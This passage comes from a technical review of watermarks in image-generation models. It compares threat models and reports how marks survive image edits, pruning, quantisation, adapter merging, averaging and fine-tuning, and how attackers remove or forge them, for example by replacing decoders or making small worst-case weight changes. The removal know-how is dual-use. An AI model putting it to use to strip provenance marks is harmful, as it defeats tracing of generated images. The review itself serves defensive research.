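| The marked weights | Stop the model from marking its images | Nearly all new images fail the test | The model loses its quality or style, or the work costs as much as training a new one |
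| The marked weights and a clean decoder or base model | Generate images without the message | The same | The clean part lacks what made the marked model attractive |
| Several marked copies | Avoid identification, or get someone else blamed | No colluder's message passes the test | The combined model makes poor images |
| An image or a model, and no harmful aim | Edit the image or adapt the model | For Alice, the message is still readable | Nobody would want the edited image or adapted model |

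With a 48-bit message, eight wrong bits are enough to escape detection, and three are enough to prevent identification among 100,000 recipients. An attacker therefore doesn't need to bring bit accuracy down to 50% to remove the watermark.

### Someone who has only an image

Fernandez and colleagues tested watermark removal on 5,000 images from Stable Signature. An attacker with general-purpose compression networks could bring bit accuracy close to 50% only by lowering PSNR below 26 decibels, a typical pixel error of more than 5%. An attacker who also had the generator's original encoder and decoder could erase the message and keep PSNR above 29 decibels. These figures compare the attacked image with the unmarked generator's version. By the same measure, marked images average only about 30 decibels before any attack, so the second attacker loses almost no additional quality.

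Fernandez and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but it holds for Stable Diffusion, whose original encoder and decoder are public.

Without the extractor, an attacker can't tell whether the message has gone. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) notes that such an attacker has to choose the strength of some removal methods blindly. But attackers may also accept more damage to the image than researchers allow for. *SynthID-Image* points out that an attacker may tolerate visible flaws, even though defenders want the watermark itself to be invisible. For example, a picture can mislead people who view it on a phone even if its PSNR isn't high.

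Papers also differ on how much this attacker knows. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026), the attacker doesn't know the watermarking algorithm, but may have a marked image and substitute models to practise on. *SemBind* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings and can request images from the service, but doesn't have the secret keys. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should remain secure when everything except the key is public. The *SemBind* assumption is better for Stable Signature and AquaLoRA, because the code for both is public and their owners can keep only the trained extractor and the messages secret.

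A forger may want to put the message in a new picture with content of their choice, or in an existing picture without visibly changing it. *Reject and Report* (2026) considers both cases. The quality requirement is stricter for an existing picture, because people may be able to compare the altered version with the original. A forger needs fewer successes than someone trying to remove the message from a whole model, since one convincing picture can be enough to damage a reputation.

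### Someone who also has the extractor

In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, an attacker with a leaked extractor could check each result and remove the message with less damage to the picture. They also warn that Bob could put another recipient's message into an ordinary photograph if he had one image from that recipient's copy, so they advise keeping the extractor private.

A public checking service would reveal less than publishing the extractor would, but an attacker could still learn from its answers. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* therefore treats an attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers separately from one who knows everything about the detector. Alice has to weigh the benefit of letting journalists or platforms check images against the help it gives attackers.

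*SynthID-Image* considers a watermark so easy to remove once its encoder or detector is public that removal becomes a less relevant threat and forgery a more important one. Publishing an image generator's weights is different, because Alice can release a marked generator and still keep her extractor private.

### Someone who has the marked weights

Papers use "white-box" to describe different attackers. Fernandez and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the extractor, while Feng and colleagues, in AquaLoRA, use it for one who has full access to the marked Stable Diffusion model and can change how it generates images or replace its decoder. AquaLoRA's claim of white-box protection therefore doesn't mean that its message would survive if the extractor leaked.

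Kung and colleagues also apply the term to the weights. Their watermark changes only the values of the weights, so the published model has the same structure as an ordinary fine-tuned one, with no separate module for a user to find and remove. They tested the watermark against two changes a user could make after release: further fine-tuning and storing the weights at lower precision. A watermark hidden this way can still be vulnerable to someone who knows the method.

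An attacker who alters the weights to remove a watermark has to preserve what makes the model worth having. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked cartoon-style model on ordinary photographs, the message faded, but so did the cartoon style. They assume that attackers can train only on public images, because creators usually don't release the images that gave a model its style.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), which concerns marks that the owner reads directly from a network's parameters, makes nearly the opposite assumption. Its attacker has the original training data but little computing power, because someone with enough computing power could train a new model instead of stealing one. This is reasonable for a large base model, but a style LoRA takes little computing power to train, so its creator depends more on keeping the training images private.

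If the message is in the decoder, someone who has an unwatermarked decoder can use that instead, with almost no visible change to the pictures. Feng and colleagues tried four replacement decoders and measured a PSNR of only 24.7 to 27.5 decibels against the original decoder's pictures. In the image tests on Stable Signature, values below 26 counted as strong distortion. But PSNR penalises any difference in fine texture, even when both versions look good, so it can overstate how much removing the watermark damages the pictures.

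A clean base model helps only someone who doesn't need the style or character that the marked model adds.

### Someone who has several copies

Colluders may be content to leave a watermark in the image as long as it doesn't identify them. When Feng and colleagues averaged two AquaLoRA models, the extractor still correctly read 96% to 97% of the bits that were the same in both models, but the bits that differed came out at random. Averaging had the same effect on Stable Signature.

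Alice could still detect such images if she gave all copies some bits in common, but she would then have fewer bits to identify recipients. The shared bits would also help when models are merged innocently. People who customise models often merge them to combine styles, which has the same effect as collusion if both models contain messages.

### Someone who means no harm

*SynthID-Image* calls a watermark robust if it survives everyday edits on average, and secure if it also survives changes that someone chooses in order to defeat it. It tests robustness with 30 kinds of edit, selected because ordinary phones and apps offer them and the edited picture remains useful.

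Published tests often leave out common edits. *SynthID-Image* notes that Stable Signature's tests left out several kinds of noise. Feng and colleagues tested the method and found that noise was one of its weak points.

Testing each edit at one high strength can also be misleading. A neural network may handle a 90-degree rotation but fail on a small one, so the largest change isn't always the hardest. *SynthID-Image* also objects to setting a different detection threshold for each edit. A real detector has to use one threshold, because the edits made to an image are unknown.

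People also change models without meaning to remove the watermark. Shi and colleagues, whose service takes the message from special words in the prompt, assume that only the service provider changes the model and that outsiders have only the images. The provider might prune or quantise the model to save money, or merge it with LoRAs to offer new styles, but has no reason to remove the message.

Shi and colleagues also describe an outsider who deliberately removes the message and claims the picture as their own, but their reported image tests use common operations such as blur and JPEG compression. They test an intruder who can alter the service's software, but they measure whether the intruder gets clear pictures without paying, not whether the message disappears.

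### What "robust" covers in different papers

*Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (Wang, 2026) shows that a watermark's survival depends heavily on the kind of change made to the model. Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, learn a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a noisy sample should move at each moment to become an image. Wang hides a message in these velocities. An auditor reads it by sending the model chosen inputs and examining the velocities it returns, so the method can't trace a picture found online.

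Wang tested 32-bit messages in a small image model and recovered every message after setting a quarter of the weights to zero, and also after rounding the weights to four bits. However, a recipient who deliberately tried to remove the watermark, without knowing the secret key, reduced bit accuracy to 48% and made every message unrecoverable.

This removal barely affected the pictures, raising FID from 1.006 to 1.007 times the clean model's. Rounding the weights to four bits raised it to 1.157 times but left the message intact. A watermark can therefore survive a change that visibly degrades the pictures and still be removable with almost no loss of quality. Wang accordingly claims only that the method suits "non-adversarial auditing".

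*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, but about a different task. It aims to prove that a suspect model derives from the owner's. A trusted authority obtains the suspect model's weights, generates images from them and tests whether a private classifier misclassifies those images in the way the owner trained the model to cause. The method doesn't put a readable message in every image, but the paper does consider recipients who deliberately change the weights.

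The table compares the claims and the tests behind them.

| Source | What the owner examines | Who might interfere | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | Any image from the model | People with an image, the extractor, the weights or two copies | Image edits and removal, fine-tuning to remove the message, averaging |
| Feng and colleagues | Any image from the model | People with full access to the marked weights | Image edits and regeneration, new decoders, added LoRAs, fine-tuning, averaging |
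| Kung and colleagues | An edited image from the model | People with the published weights | After release: fine-tuning and quantisation |
| Shi and colleagues | Any full-quality image from the service | Outsiders with images; the provider, without meaning to | Image edits, pruning, quantisation, merging with LoRAs |
| Wang | Velocities from a suspect model | Recipients of the model, though the claim covers only non-adversarial audits | Pruning, rounding, fine-tuning, targeted removal |
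| Qi and colleagues | Images made with a suspect model's weights | Recipients who change the weights by a limited amount | Fine-tuning, random and worst-case weight changes |

Stable Signature covers the widest range of attackers in the table, but its tests omit the simplest model-level removal, replacing the decoder, which AquaLoRA's tests include. Each paper has tests the other lacks, so calling one method "more robust" means little without specifying the attacker and the change they make.

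### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, researchers choose the edits in advance and report how often detection succeeds. An adaptive attacker looks at the defence first and then chooses the change most likely to defeat it. If d is 1 when the detector flags an image and 0 when it doesn't, the two measures are

average detection = E[d(τ(x))]

worst-case detection = E[min d(τ(x))],

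where x is a marked image and τ a change to it. The first measure averages over a fixed list of changes. The second takes, for each image, the most damaging change that the attacker can find and that leaves the picture good enough to use.

Suppose a test applies ten edits separately, and the detector flags 99% of images after each of nine edits but only 10% after the tenth. The average detection rate is about 90%. An attacker who knows this will use the tenth edit every time, so at most 10% of their images will be flagged. Adding more edits to the test helps only if they include the one the attacker would choose.

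The same problem arises with changes to weights. Qi and colleagues tested SleeperMark, an ownership watermark that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. After 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on any of four datasets, they could still verify it at least 98% of the time, at a false positive rate of one in a million. Random changes to the weights noticeably weakened the watermark only at a size of 0.009, but a change of 0.0003, 30 times smaller, was enough when they chose the most damaging direction. (The paper later calls the difference tenfold.) Surviving thousands of training steps is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive a small change chosen to damage it.

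Qi and colleagues respond with a mathematical guarantee. During verification, they add random noise to the suspect model's weights many times and measure how often the watermark still appears. If it appears often enough, they can prove that verification would also succeed after any change to the weights that stays below a certain size. In their experiments, verification succeeded more than 96% of the time after deliberate changes that defeated the earlier methods completely.

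The guarantee covers only changes to the model up to a certain size. An attacker cares only about the quality of the pictures, so the guarantee would not cover a larger change that leaves that quality intact.

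## Does the message survive pruning, quantisation and merging?

Tests of pruning, quantisation and merging show whether an owner can still trace images from a model that someone has compressed or customised. They provide little evidence about whether the message would withstand a determined attacker.

### What each change does to the weights

In a toy example, a small part of a network adds up six weights, and a watermark raises each weight by 0.02. This raises the sum by 0.12, and the extractor tests for that rise. The last column of the table shows how much of the rise remains when the marked and original weights undergo the same change.

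| | Weights | Rise from the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81, −0.46, 0.22, −0.09, 0.04, −0.58 | – |
| Marked | 0.83, −0.44, 0.24, −0.07, 0.06, −0.56 | 0.12 |
| Marked, smallest third pruned | 0.83, −0.44, 0.24, 0, 0, −0.56 | 0.08 |
| Marked, rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 0.8, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.20 |
| Marked, with a style adapter added | 0.93, −0.39, 0.16, −0.04, 0.02, −0.54 | 0.12 |
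| Marked, averaged with the original | 0.82, −0.45, 0.23, −0.08, 0.05, −0.57 | 0.06 |

A real watermark raises some weights and lowers others, and its trace is a pattern in the picture, but the principle is the same.

Pruning sets two of the six weights to zero, and the other four still contain their share of the watermark. Rounding doesn't weaken the watermark on average, even though the watermark changes each weight by only 0.02 and the rounding step is 0.1. Four of the six weights round to the same value with or without the watermark, but the other two cross a rounding boundary and move by a full 0.1. Among 1,000 weights spread evenly between the steps, about 200 would cross a boundary, for a total rise of 20, which equals 1,000 changes of 0.02.

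Spreading a message across many weights also protects it from random changes. If a watermark moves 10,000 weights by 0.001 each in a consistent pattern, the changes add up to 10. Random noise that is nine times larger on each weight mostly cancels out, and typically adds up to about 0.9.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.009 to the weights of their small diffusion models, which carried 64-bit messages. Bit accuracy, which had been 99.9%, stayed at 98% or higher in four of the five models and fell to 91.4% in the fifth. As they increased the noise, FID worsened well before bit accuracy did. This is a little surprising, because the noise visibly damaged fine texture and they had concluded that the message is mostly in fine detail.

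### Pruning

*Beyond Semantic Prompts* reports the most systematic tests of changes to the model. Shi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to take a 48-bit message from special words in the prompt. They pruned each layer separately, zeroing up to 90% of its weights, smallest first. With up to 70% of the weights pruned, bit accuracy was near perfect, as was the detection rate at a false positive rate of one in a million.

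They don't report image quality at each pruning level. Up to 70%, this hardly matters to the owner, because any usable pictures still contain the message. Between 70% and 90%, however, a pruned model might still make usable pictures without a readable message.

In *AuthenLoRA*, Shi and colleagues trained a style and a message into the same LoRA, then measured both message accuracy and image quality as they pruned it. After they set 70% of the LoRA's parameters to zero, bit accuracy was 95% and every image passed the detection test. Further pruning raised FID sharply, so a user couldn't prune away the message and keep the style. But the test left the base model intact, so it doesn't show how quickly images deteriorate when someone prunes the whole network.

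Pruning 70% of the weights removes the smallest ones, which contribute little. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 50% account for only 7% of the sum of squared weights, the smallest 70% for 22%, and the smallest 90% for 56%. This fits with the message surviving up to 70% pruning and the pictures deteriorating just above that level.

It also means pruning percentages are hard to compare between papers. Zhao and colleagues zeroed a random 3% of the weights, including large ones. Bit accuracy fell from 99.9% to between 91.9% and 97.9% in four models, and did not change in the fifth. By the same calculation, removing a random 3% of the weights has about as much effect as removing the smallest 38%. This makes the test harsher than it looks, but doesn't explain why bit accuracy fell further than it did in Stable Diffusion with 70% pruning. Zhao and colleagues also used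 very different models, which were small and worked directly on pixels.

### Quantisation

A billion weights take up four gigabytes in FP32, which uses 32 bits per weight. In INT4, they take up half a gigabyte, but each stored weight can have only 16 values. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi and colleagues tested these two formats and five in between: FP16, BF16, INT8 and two versions of FP8, which divide eight bits differently between range and precision.

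Even with INT4 quantisation, bit accuracy was above 98%, about the same as without it, and the test detected the watermark in nearly all images. Shi and colleagues found similar results when they quantised the AuthenLoRA adapter to as few as four bits.

The paper doesn't report image quality for the quantised versions of the prompt-word model. Any loss of quality would make the compressed model less attractive but wouldn't help a user escape the watermark. On this evidence, a distributor has little reason to worry about ordinary quantisation down to four bits.

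### Adding an adapter

Papers use "merging" for two operations with very different effects on a watermark. One of them adds a style or character LoRA to the marked weights:

W_new = W + αΔW_watermark + βΔW_style,

where α and β set the strength of each part. The watermark term stays at full strength, as in the example with six weights. The message can still become harder to read if the new adapter changes the picture in ways that resemble or hide the watermark's pattern.

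The table gives bit accuracy on unedited images. ControlNet, one of the additions, is a separate network that guides the picture with an outline, a depth map or a pose. LCM-LoRA is an adapter that cuts generation to as few as four steps.

| Marked model | Addition | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AquaLoRA, character models | One style LoRA | 92.6% |
| AquaLoRA, style models | One character LoRA | 93.9% |
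| AquaLoRA | ControlNet, seven kinds tested separately | 93.2% to 95.9% |
| AquaLoRA | LCM-LoRA | 97.0% |
| Prompt-word model | Four style LoRAs | Above 90% |
| AuthenLoRA | Five style LoRAs | Above 90% |
| AuthenLoRA | Five random LoRAs | Above 97% |
| LoRA-Key | Five LoRAs | 94.4% |

Feng and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8% for AquaLoRA on customised models without additions, so adding one LoRA lowered accuracy by only about one or two percentage points. ControlNet made little difference. LCM-LoRA even improved accuracy, perhaps because its pictures have less content and smoother colours, which make the watermark stand out.

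The message became gradually harder to recover as *LoRA-Key* added more LoRA adapters. Bit accuracy fell from 98.2% with one LoRA to 94.4% with five on unedited images, and from 97.9% to 94.1% on edited images. The detection rate for edited images was still above 96% with five LoRAs.

With four style LoRAs, the prompt-word model's reported bit accuracy and detection rate both stayed above 90%. This is good enough to detect that an image came from the model, but may not be enough to identify the user. At 90% bit accuracy, an image has 4.8 wrong bits on average, while a service with 100,000 users can accept at most two. If errors were independent, only about 13% of images would meet that limit, though clustered errors could raise that share.

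Random adapters did less harm than real styles in the AuthenLoRA test, perhaps because random changes mostly cancel out while a style consistently changes the texture and colour of every picture. Tests with random adapters are therefore a poor substitute for tests with the LoRAs people use.

*LoRA-Key* tries to reduce this interference by training the watermark in directions that affect a picture's content as little as possible. This lowered the cosine similarity between the watermark's weight changes and those of other adapters from close to 1, where they point in nearly the same direction, to close to 0, where they are nearly at right angles. Bit accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the style LoRA. It was 95.2% with 32 channels, 98.2% with 64 (the same number as the watermark LoRA) and 95.8% with 320.

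Some combinations work much less well. Shi and colleagues also trained separate watermark and style adapters in four formats, which build the added weight matrix in different ways. None of the style adapters reduced the accuracy of a watermark in an ordinary LoRA, which was 95.9% on its own and 96% to 97% with a style adapter added. But when both adapters used a format called LoHa, adding the style reduced the watermark's accuracy from 90.4% to 80.5% and its detection rate from 89% to 45%, even though the watermark was still at full strength in the weights. Training the style and the message together in one LoHa adapter gave an accuracy of 92.7% and a detection rate of 99%.

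People can also add a marked adapter to a base model that the adapter's creator never used. Shi and colleagues combined four AuthenLoRA adapters with six realistic and cartoon-style base models, and bit accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 99.3%. *LoRA-Key* reports somewhat lower accuracy, 90.7% to 94.0%, on three community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with detection rates of 92% to 97%.

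### Averaging with an unmarked model

The other kind of merging takes a weighted average of two complete models. If a share λ of the result comes from the unmarked original, then

W_new = (1 − λ)(W + αΔW) + λW = W + (1 − λ)αΔW.

Averaging a marked model's weights with those of an unmarked model weakens the watermark, because the unmarked model contains none. An equal blend of a marked AquaLoRA model and its unmarked original would be identical to a model marked at half strength, with α at 0.525 instead of 1.05. An equal blend of one marked model and three unmarked ones would leave the watermark at a quarter of its strength.

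Blending of this kind seems common. Six of the 25 community models on which Feng and colleagues tested AquaLoRA have "mix" in their names. But nobody appears to have published a test that averages a marked image generator with an unmarked one and measures whether the message survives. All the merging results in the table above come from adding something to a model whose watermark remains at full strength.

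When Feng and colleagues averaged two AquaLoRA models marked with different messages, the bits that the messages had in common stayed readable. But both models contained those bits at full strength, and averaging a marked model with an unmarked one would weaken every bit.

Their tests of different values of α are more relevant. They found that values that make the message more accurate also make the pictures match the original model's less closely. Averaging the marked model with the unmarked original involves the same trade-off, bringing the pictures closer to the original model's but weakening the message.

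A rough calculation suggests the loss could be serious. Suppose the extractor's output for each bit is a signal proportional to the watermark's strength, plus normally distributed noise from the picture. An accuracy of 95.8% would then imply a signal 1.73 times the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the signal would reduce accuracy to about 81%, or nine wrong bits out of 48, when detection allows only seven. Quartering it would reduce accuracy to about 67%. Real extractors are not this simple, so the true figures could be quite different, but the calculation shows why good results with added adapters cannot replace a test of averaging.

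The pruning results are reassuring because pruning enough to remove the message ruins the pictures. That argument is also weaker for merging. Averaging a customised model with its base halves the style along with the message, which would put off someone who wants the style at full strength. But a person who blends two styles wants only part of each, and could end up with a model they like and an unreadable message without having tried to remove it.

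A watermark could also be weakened when only one adapter is used. If a creator merges a watermark into a style LoRA and a user applies that LoRA at half strength, both the style and the watermark are halved.

For language models, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) treats merging with the unwatermarked base model as the worst case and makes watermarks more durable by simulating merges during training.

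## Does the message survive further fine-tuning?

Further fine-tuning can erase the watermark within a few hundred steps, though the people who do it seldom care whether the watermark survives. Unlike pruning, quantisation and merging, fine-tuning trains the model on new pictures, usually to teach it a style, a character or a product.

### Why ordinary training erases a message

Yu and colleagues trained GANs to put a message in their output by hiding it in every training image. Fine-tuning on images without the message has the opposite effect, because adding the message is now a small error on each image, and training reduces that error.

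The usual training loss, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖², shows how much the error costs. Suppose the original network predicts the noise in the new pictures as well as possible, and the watermark shifts its estimate of the finished latent by d. The loss then rises by an average of

(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) × ‖d‖²,

where ᾱ_t is close to 1 when the latent contains little noise and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. Training can remove this extra loss by shrinking d to zero. No other part of the loss depends on the message, so nothing pushes d back up.

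Ordinary training penalises the watermark's shift most heavily in the last denoising steps, which also matter most for the message. The factor in front of ‖d‖² is 99 at ᾱ_t = 0.99, 1 at ᾱ_t = 0.5, and about 0.01 at ᾱ_t = 0.01. When Rebuffi and colleagues ran an unmarked network for the early steps and switched to DistSeal's marked network only for the last few, bit accuracy was still high, so the last steps are enough to put the message in the picture.

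### DistSeal's forgetting test

Rebuffi and colleagues simulated a user who adapts a marked model to their own pictures by training a LoRA on 50 unmarked photographs from one ImageNet category. They tried this on the diffusion model and an autoregressive one, with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows bit accuracy before fine-tuning and after 2,500 steps.

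| Marked model | Before | Lower learning rate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 99.5% | about 82% | about 70% |
| Autoregressive | 94.9% | about 76% | about 65% |

(The paper misprints the results after fine-tuning as percentages below 1, such as "0.82%".)

The autoregressive model ended up lower mainly because it started lower. Both models lost 17 to 19 percentage points at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one.

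DistSeal's message has 64 bits. Keeping the false positive rate below one in a million requires at least 51 matching bits, so at most 13 can be wrong. At 82% accuracy, the result for the lower learning rate, the diffusion model's images have 11.5 wrong bits on average, and about three quarters of them would pass if errors were independent. At 70%, they have 19 wrong bits on average, and only about 6% would pass. Identifying one recipient among 100,000 requires 58 matching bits, which only about one image in twenty would reach even at 82% accuracy.

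The test covers one narrow category, and Rebuffi and colleagues don't report image quality after fine-tuning, so we can't tell which of the two learning rates a real user would choose. The direction of the result is still clear, and they list forgetting as a limitation of putting the message in this part of the model.

A message in the decoder avoids the problem, because training the denoising network leaves the decoder's weights unchanged.

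### Training a new style into a marked model

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested messages against three common ways of customising Stable Diffusion. In one test, the researchers marked version 1.4 with AquaLoRA, then used a LoRA and about 1,200 pictures to train it to draw in the style of the anime series Naruto. After 20 training steps, they detected the message in 80% to 85% of images at a false positive rate of one in a million. After 200 steps, they detected it in at most one image in a thousand. This was true for style LoRAs of every size they tried, from 20 to 640 channels.

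The other two kinds of customisation damaged the watermark just as much. After 200 steps of DreamBooth training on a particular subject, the watermark was detectable in 3% of images. When a ControlNet was trained to follow outlines, the watermark was detectable in 23% of images after 30 steps and in none after 50.

These results seem to contradict the merging tests, in which adding a style LoRA lowered AquaLoRA's bit accuracy by only one or two percentage points and adding a ControlNet made little difference. The likely explanation is that the merging tests used ready-made additions. A style LoRA trained on an unmarked model has learned nothing about the watermark. But when a LoRA is trained on top of the marked model, using pictures without the message, it can lower its loss by cancelling the message as well as by learning the style. An owner can therefore expect the message to last when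 users add downloaded files, but to disappear when they train their own.

AquaLoRA's own fine-tuning test looks more favourable, because the model's cartoon style faded along with the message. Feng and colleagues also found that a watermark LoRA with 512 channels survived the training better than one with 320.

Losing the style along with the message deters only someone who wants to keep the style. A person who fine-tunes the model for a different style, as in the Naruto test, wants to replace the old one anyway and can remove the message without intending to.

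### Fine-tuning the decoder

The message is no longer protected once someone fine-tunes the decoder itself. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove Stable Signature's message this way, artefacts appeared in the images before bit accuracy had fallen far. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, later fine-tuned a marked Stable Diffusion 2.1 decoder so that its images escaped detection and kept their visual quality. The artefacts in the first experiment were therefore due to a weakness of that attempt, and an owner can't rely on removal to damage the images.

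Wang and colleagues also found that Stable Signature's message was highly vulnerable to fine-tuning Stable Diffusion's decoder on COCO photographs. The same fine-tuning barely affected SleeperMark's message, which is in the denoising network. So a message in either part of the model is safe only from training of the other part.

OmniMark, which calculates a marked decoder for each recipient, uses training that is meant to keep the message readable after small changes to the decoder's weights. To see why this could help, suppose that moving the weights a distance s from their released values raises the message loss by about ½ks². If training makes k four times smaller, the weights can move twice as far before the loss reaches the same level.

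Training the message to withstand weight changes delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it, since a user can always fine-tune for longer. The kind of change used in that training also matters. Random changes mostly cancel out, but fine-tuning on unmarked images pushes the weights consistently towards producing images without the message.

### SleeperMark: hiding the message behind a trigger

SleeperMark instead tries to limit forgetting by making the model add its message only when the prompt begins with a secret trigger, a rare string of characters that users are very unlikely to type or include in their training captions.

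SleeperMark's first training stage resembles AquaLoRA's and also turns a 48-bit message into a fixed latent offset, δ. But its extractor passes the image through the model's own encoder and reads the resulting latent instead of the pixels. Wang and colleagues found that this made the message robust to common edits even though they hadn't simulated any edits in training.

In the second stage, the program pairs each ordinary prompt y with a triggered version y*. It compares the marked network's estimate of the finished latent, ẑ, with the original network's estimate, ẑ_orig, and minimises

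η w₁(t) ‖ẑ(y*) − (ẑ_orig(y*) + δ)‖² + w₂(t) ‖ẑ(y*) − ẑ_orig(y*)‖² + ‖ẑ(y) − ẑ_orig(y)‖².

The first term trains the network to add the offset when the prompt contains the trigger. The middle term keeps the network close to the original for triggered prompts, mainly at high noise levels. The last term keeps its behaviour the same as the original's when the trigger is absent. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and are equal at noise level 250 out of 1,000, with w₁ larger below that level and w₂ larger above it. This concentrates the watermark in the late steps, when little noise remains and the network can estimate the finished latent accurately. The constant η, 0.02 for Stable Diffusion, balances the strength of the message against changes to the pictures.

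Wang and colleagues trained only the attention weights in the second half of the U-Net. Training the first half also embedded the message, but it made the images differ much more from the original model's.

Before any customisation, 99.2% of the bits were read from triggered images, and 99.9% of those images were detected. The detection rate was 98.4% after common edits and was lowest for random noise, at 89%. Triggered images were also closer to the original model's images than AquaLoRA's were, with a DreamSim distance of 0.108 compared with 0.176.

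### SleeperMark after customisation

The table gives the share of images detected after customisation, at a false positive rate of one in a million. WatermarkDM is Wang and colleagues' name for Zhao and colleagues' technique, in which a meaningless prompt produces a chosen picture. Its watermark counts as detected if the secret prompt still produces a recognisable copy of that picture.

| Customisation | Training steps | AquaLoRA | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark |
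|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style LoRA, 20 channels | 20 | 82% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Style LoRA, 20 channels | 200 | 0.1% | 74% | 99.8% |
| Style LoRA, 20 channels | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |
| Style LoRA, 640 channels | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| DreamBooth | 200 | 3% | 89% | 99.9% |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 0.3% | 21% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet | 200 | 0% | 69% | 98.3% |
| ControlNet | 20,000 | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |

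SleeperMark did not interfere with customisation. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the model could draw a rabbit as a ninja in the new style, and after 1,000 steps of DreamBooth it had learned the main features of a particular corgi. Watermark detection fell fastest with DreamBooth, which changes every weight in the denoising network.

Part of the explanation is that the user's training captions don't contain the trigger, so no training example penalises the offset. But this can't be the whole explanation, because WatermarkDM's secret prompt doesn't appear in the captions either, and WatermarkDM still failed.

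Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from what the network learns. WatermarkDM trains it to produce one picture for one prompt, much as it would learn any new subject, and learning later subjects interferes with that association. SleeperMark puts its trigger in front of thousands of different prompts and trains the network to produce the same offset each time, so the network can learn the trigger's effect separately from the pictures' content. Changes to the model's subjects or style then disturb that effect less.

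To examine this, they fine-tuned all the weights of a marked model on COCO photographs. In each layer, they compared the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights with the direction in which watermarking had moved them. The changes that worked against the watermark were mainly in layers that had contributed little to it. This fits their explanation, although a comparison of weights can't show that the separation caused the message to last. They also found that longer triggers lasted better through 5,000 steps of LoRA training but slightly reduced similarity to the original pictures.

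SleeperMark helps an owner who suspects that a service is running a copy of their model. The owner sends the service triggered prompts, reads the messages from the pictures that come back and averages the results. Like other methods that rely on a secret prompt, SleeperMark can't trace a picture found online.

SleeperMark's message lasts largely because the user's training never activates it. A message that appears in every picture adds to the loss at every training step, so it would be hard to make it as durable.

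### A message in the model's velocities

Wang, who was not part of the SleeperMark team, also keeps the message out of ordinary pictures, by hiding it in the velocities of a flow-matching model. The marked model's velocity is

v(x, t) = u(x, t) + a sin(2πt) q,

where u is the original velocity at sample x and time t, a sets the strength, and q is a direction that encodes the message. Time runs from 0 to 1 during generation.

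A secret key assigns each bit its own axis, at right angles to the others. A 1 adds that axis to q and a 0 subtracts it. For example, with two bits and axes e₁ and e₂, the message 10 gives q = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. The sine is positive in the first half of generation and negative in the second, so the watermark pushes the sample one way and then back. The finished picture hardly changes. With 32-bit messages in a small image model, the squared difference from the original model's picture averaged 0.16% of the picture's total squared pixel values.

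To read the message, an auditor sends the model many noisy samples at random times. The auditor multiplies each returned velocity by sin(2πt), averages the results and checks the sign along each secret axis. The original velocities mostly average out, but the watermark remains because sin²(2πt) is never negative and averages one half. Most tests on the small model used 4,096 queries, although 32 were enough for a five-bit message.

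Ordinary training barely embeds this watermark. The small model's output has 3,072 numbers, so an error along 32 secret axes has little effect on the average loss. In one comparison, the watermark reached a strength of only 0.04 against a target of 1.5. Adding a separate loss term for errors along the secret axes raised the strength to 1.42.

### Fine-tuning and compressing the velocity watermark

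The table shows how often Wang recovered the complete message after changing the small model. In some tests, the owner had embedded the message with a LoRA and a few selected layers, and in others by training all the weights. Each fine-tuning run lasted 1,000 steps.

| Change to the model | LoRA, 5 bits, only the embedding parameters changed | LoRA, 5 bits, whole model changed | All weights, 5 bits, whole model changed | All weights, 32 bits, whole model changed |
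|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% pruning | 77% | not given | 10% | 0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits per weight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounding to 2 bits per weight | 68% | not given | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 100% | 55% | 100% | 12% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 96% | 6% | 77% | 0% |

Recovery was 96% when fine-tuning could change only the parameters that the owner had used for embedding, and 6% when it could change the whole model. Guessing a five-bit message succeeds about 3% of the time, so 6% is close to failure. The lower figure is more realistic because someone who receives the merged weights has no reason to limit training to the owner's chosen parameters. The first column therefore makes the watermark look much more robust than it is. The 77% recovery after 50% pruning has the same limitation. When Wang pruned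 half of a whole model, recovery was 10% at best.

Embedding the message in all the weights made it last longer. With five bits, recovery after whole-model fine-tuning at the higher rate was 77% instead of 6%. With 32 bits, bit accuracy was 71% instead of 52%. This might help explain why DistSeal's message faded more slowly than AquaLoRA's. DistSeal trains its message into all of the denoising network's weights, while AquaLoRA uses a LoRA. But the DistSeal and AquaLoRA tests used different models, pictures and learning rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

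The recovery rates understate how much of the 32-bit message survives, because recovery requires every bit to be correct. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, Wang recovered the complete message only 12% of the time but read 95% of the bits correctly, or about 30 out of 32. That is enough to meet a threshold with a false positive rate below one in a million. At the higher rate, about 23 bits were correct, and a random message would match at least that many about once in 100 tries.

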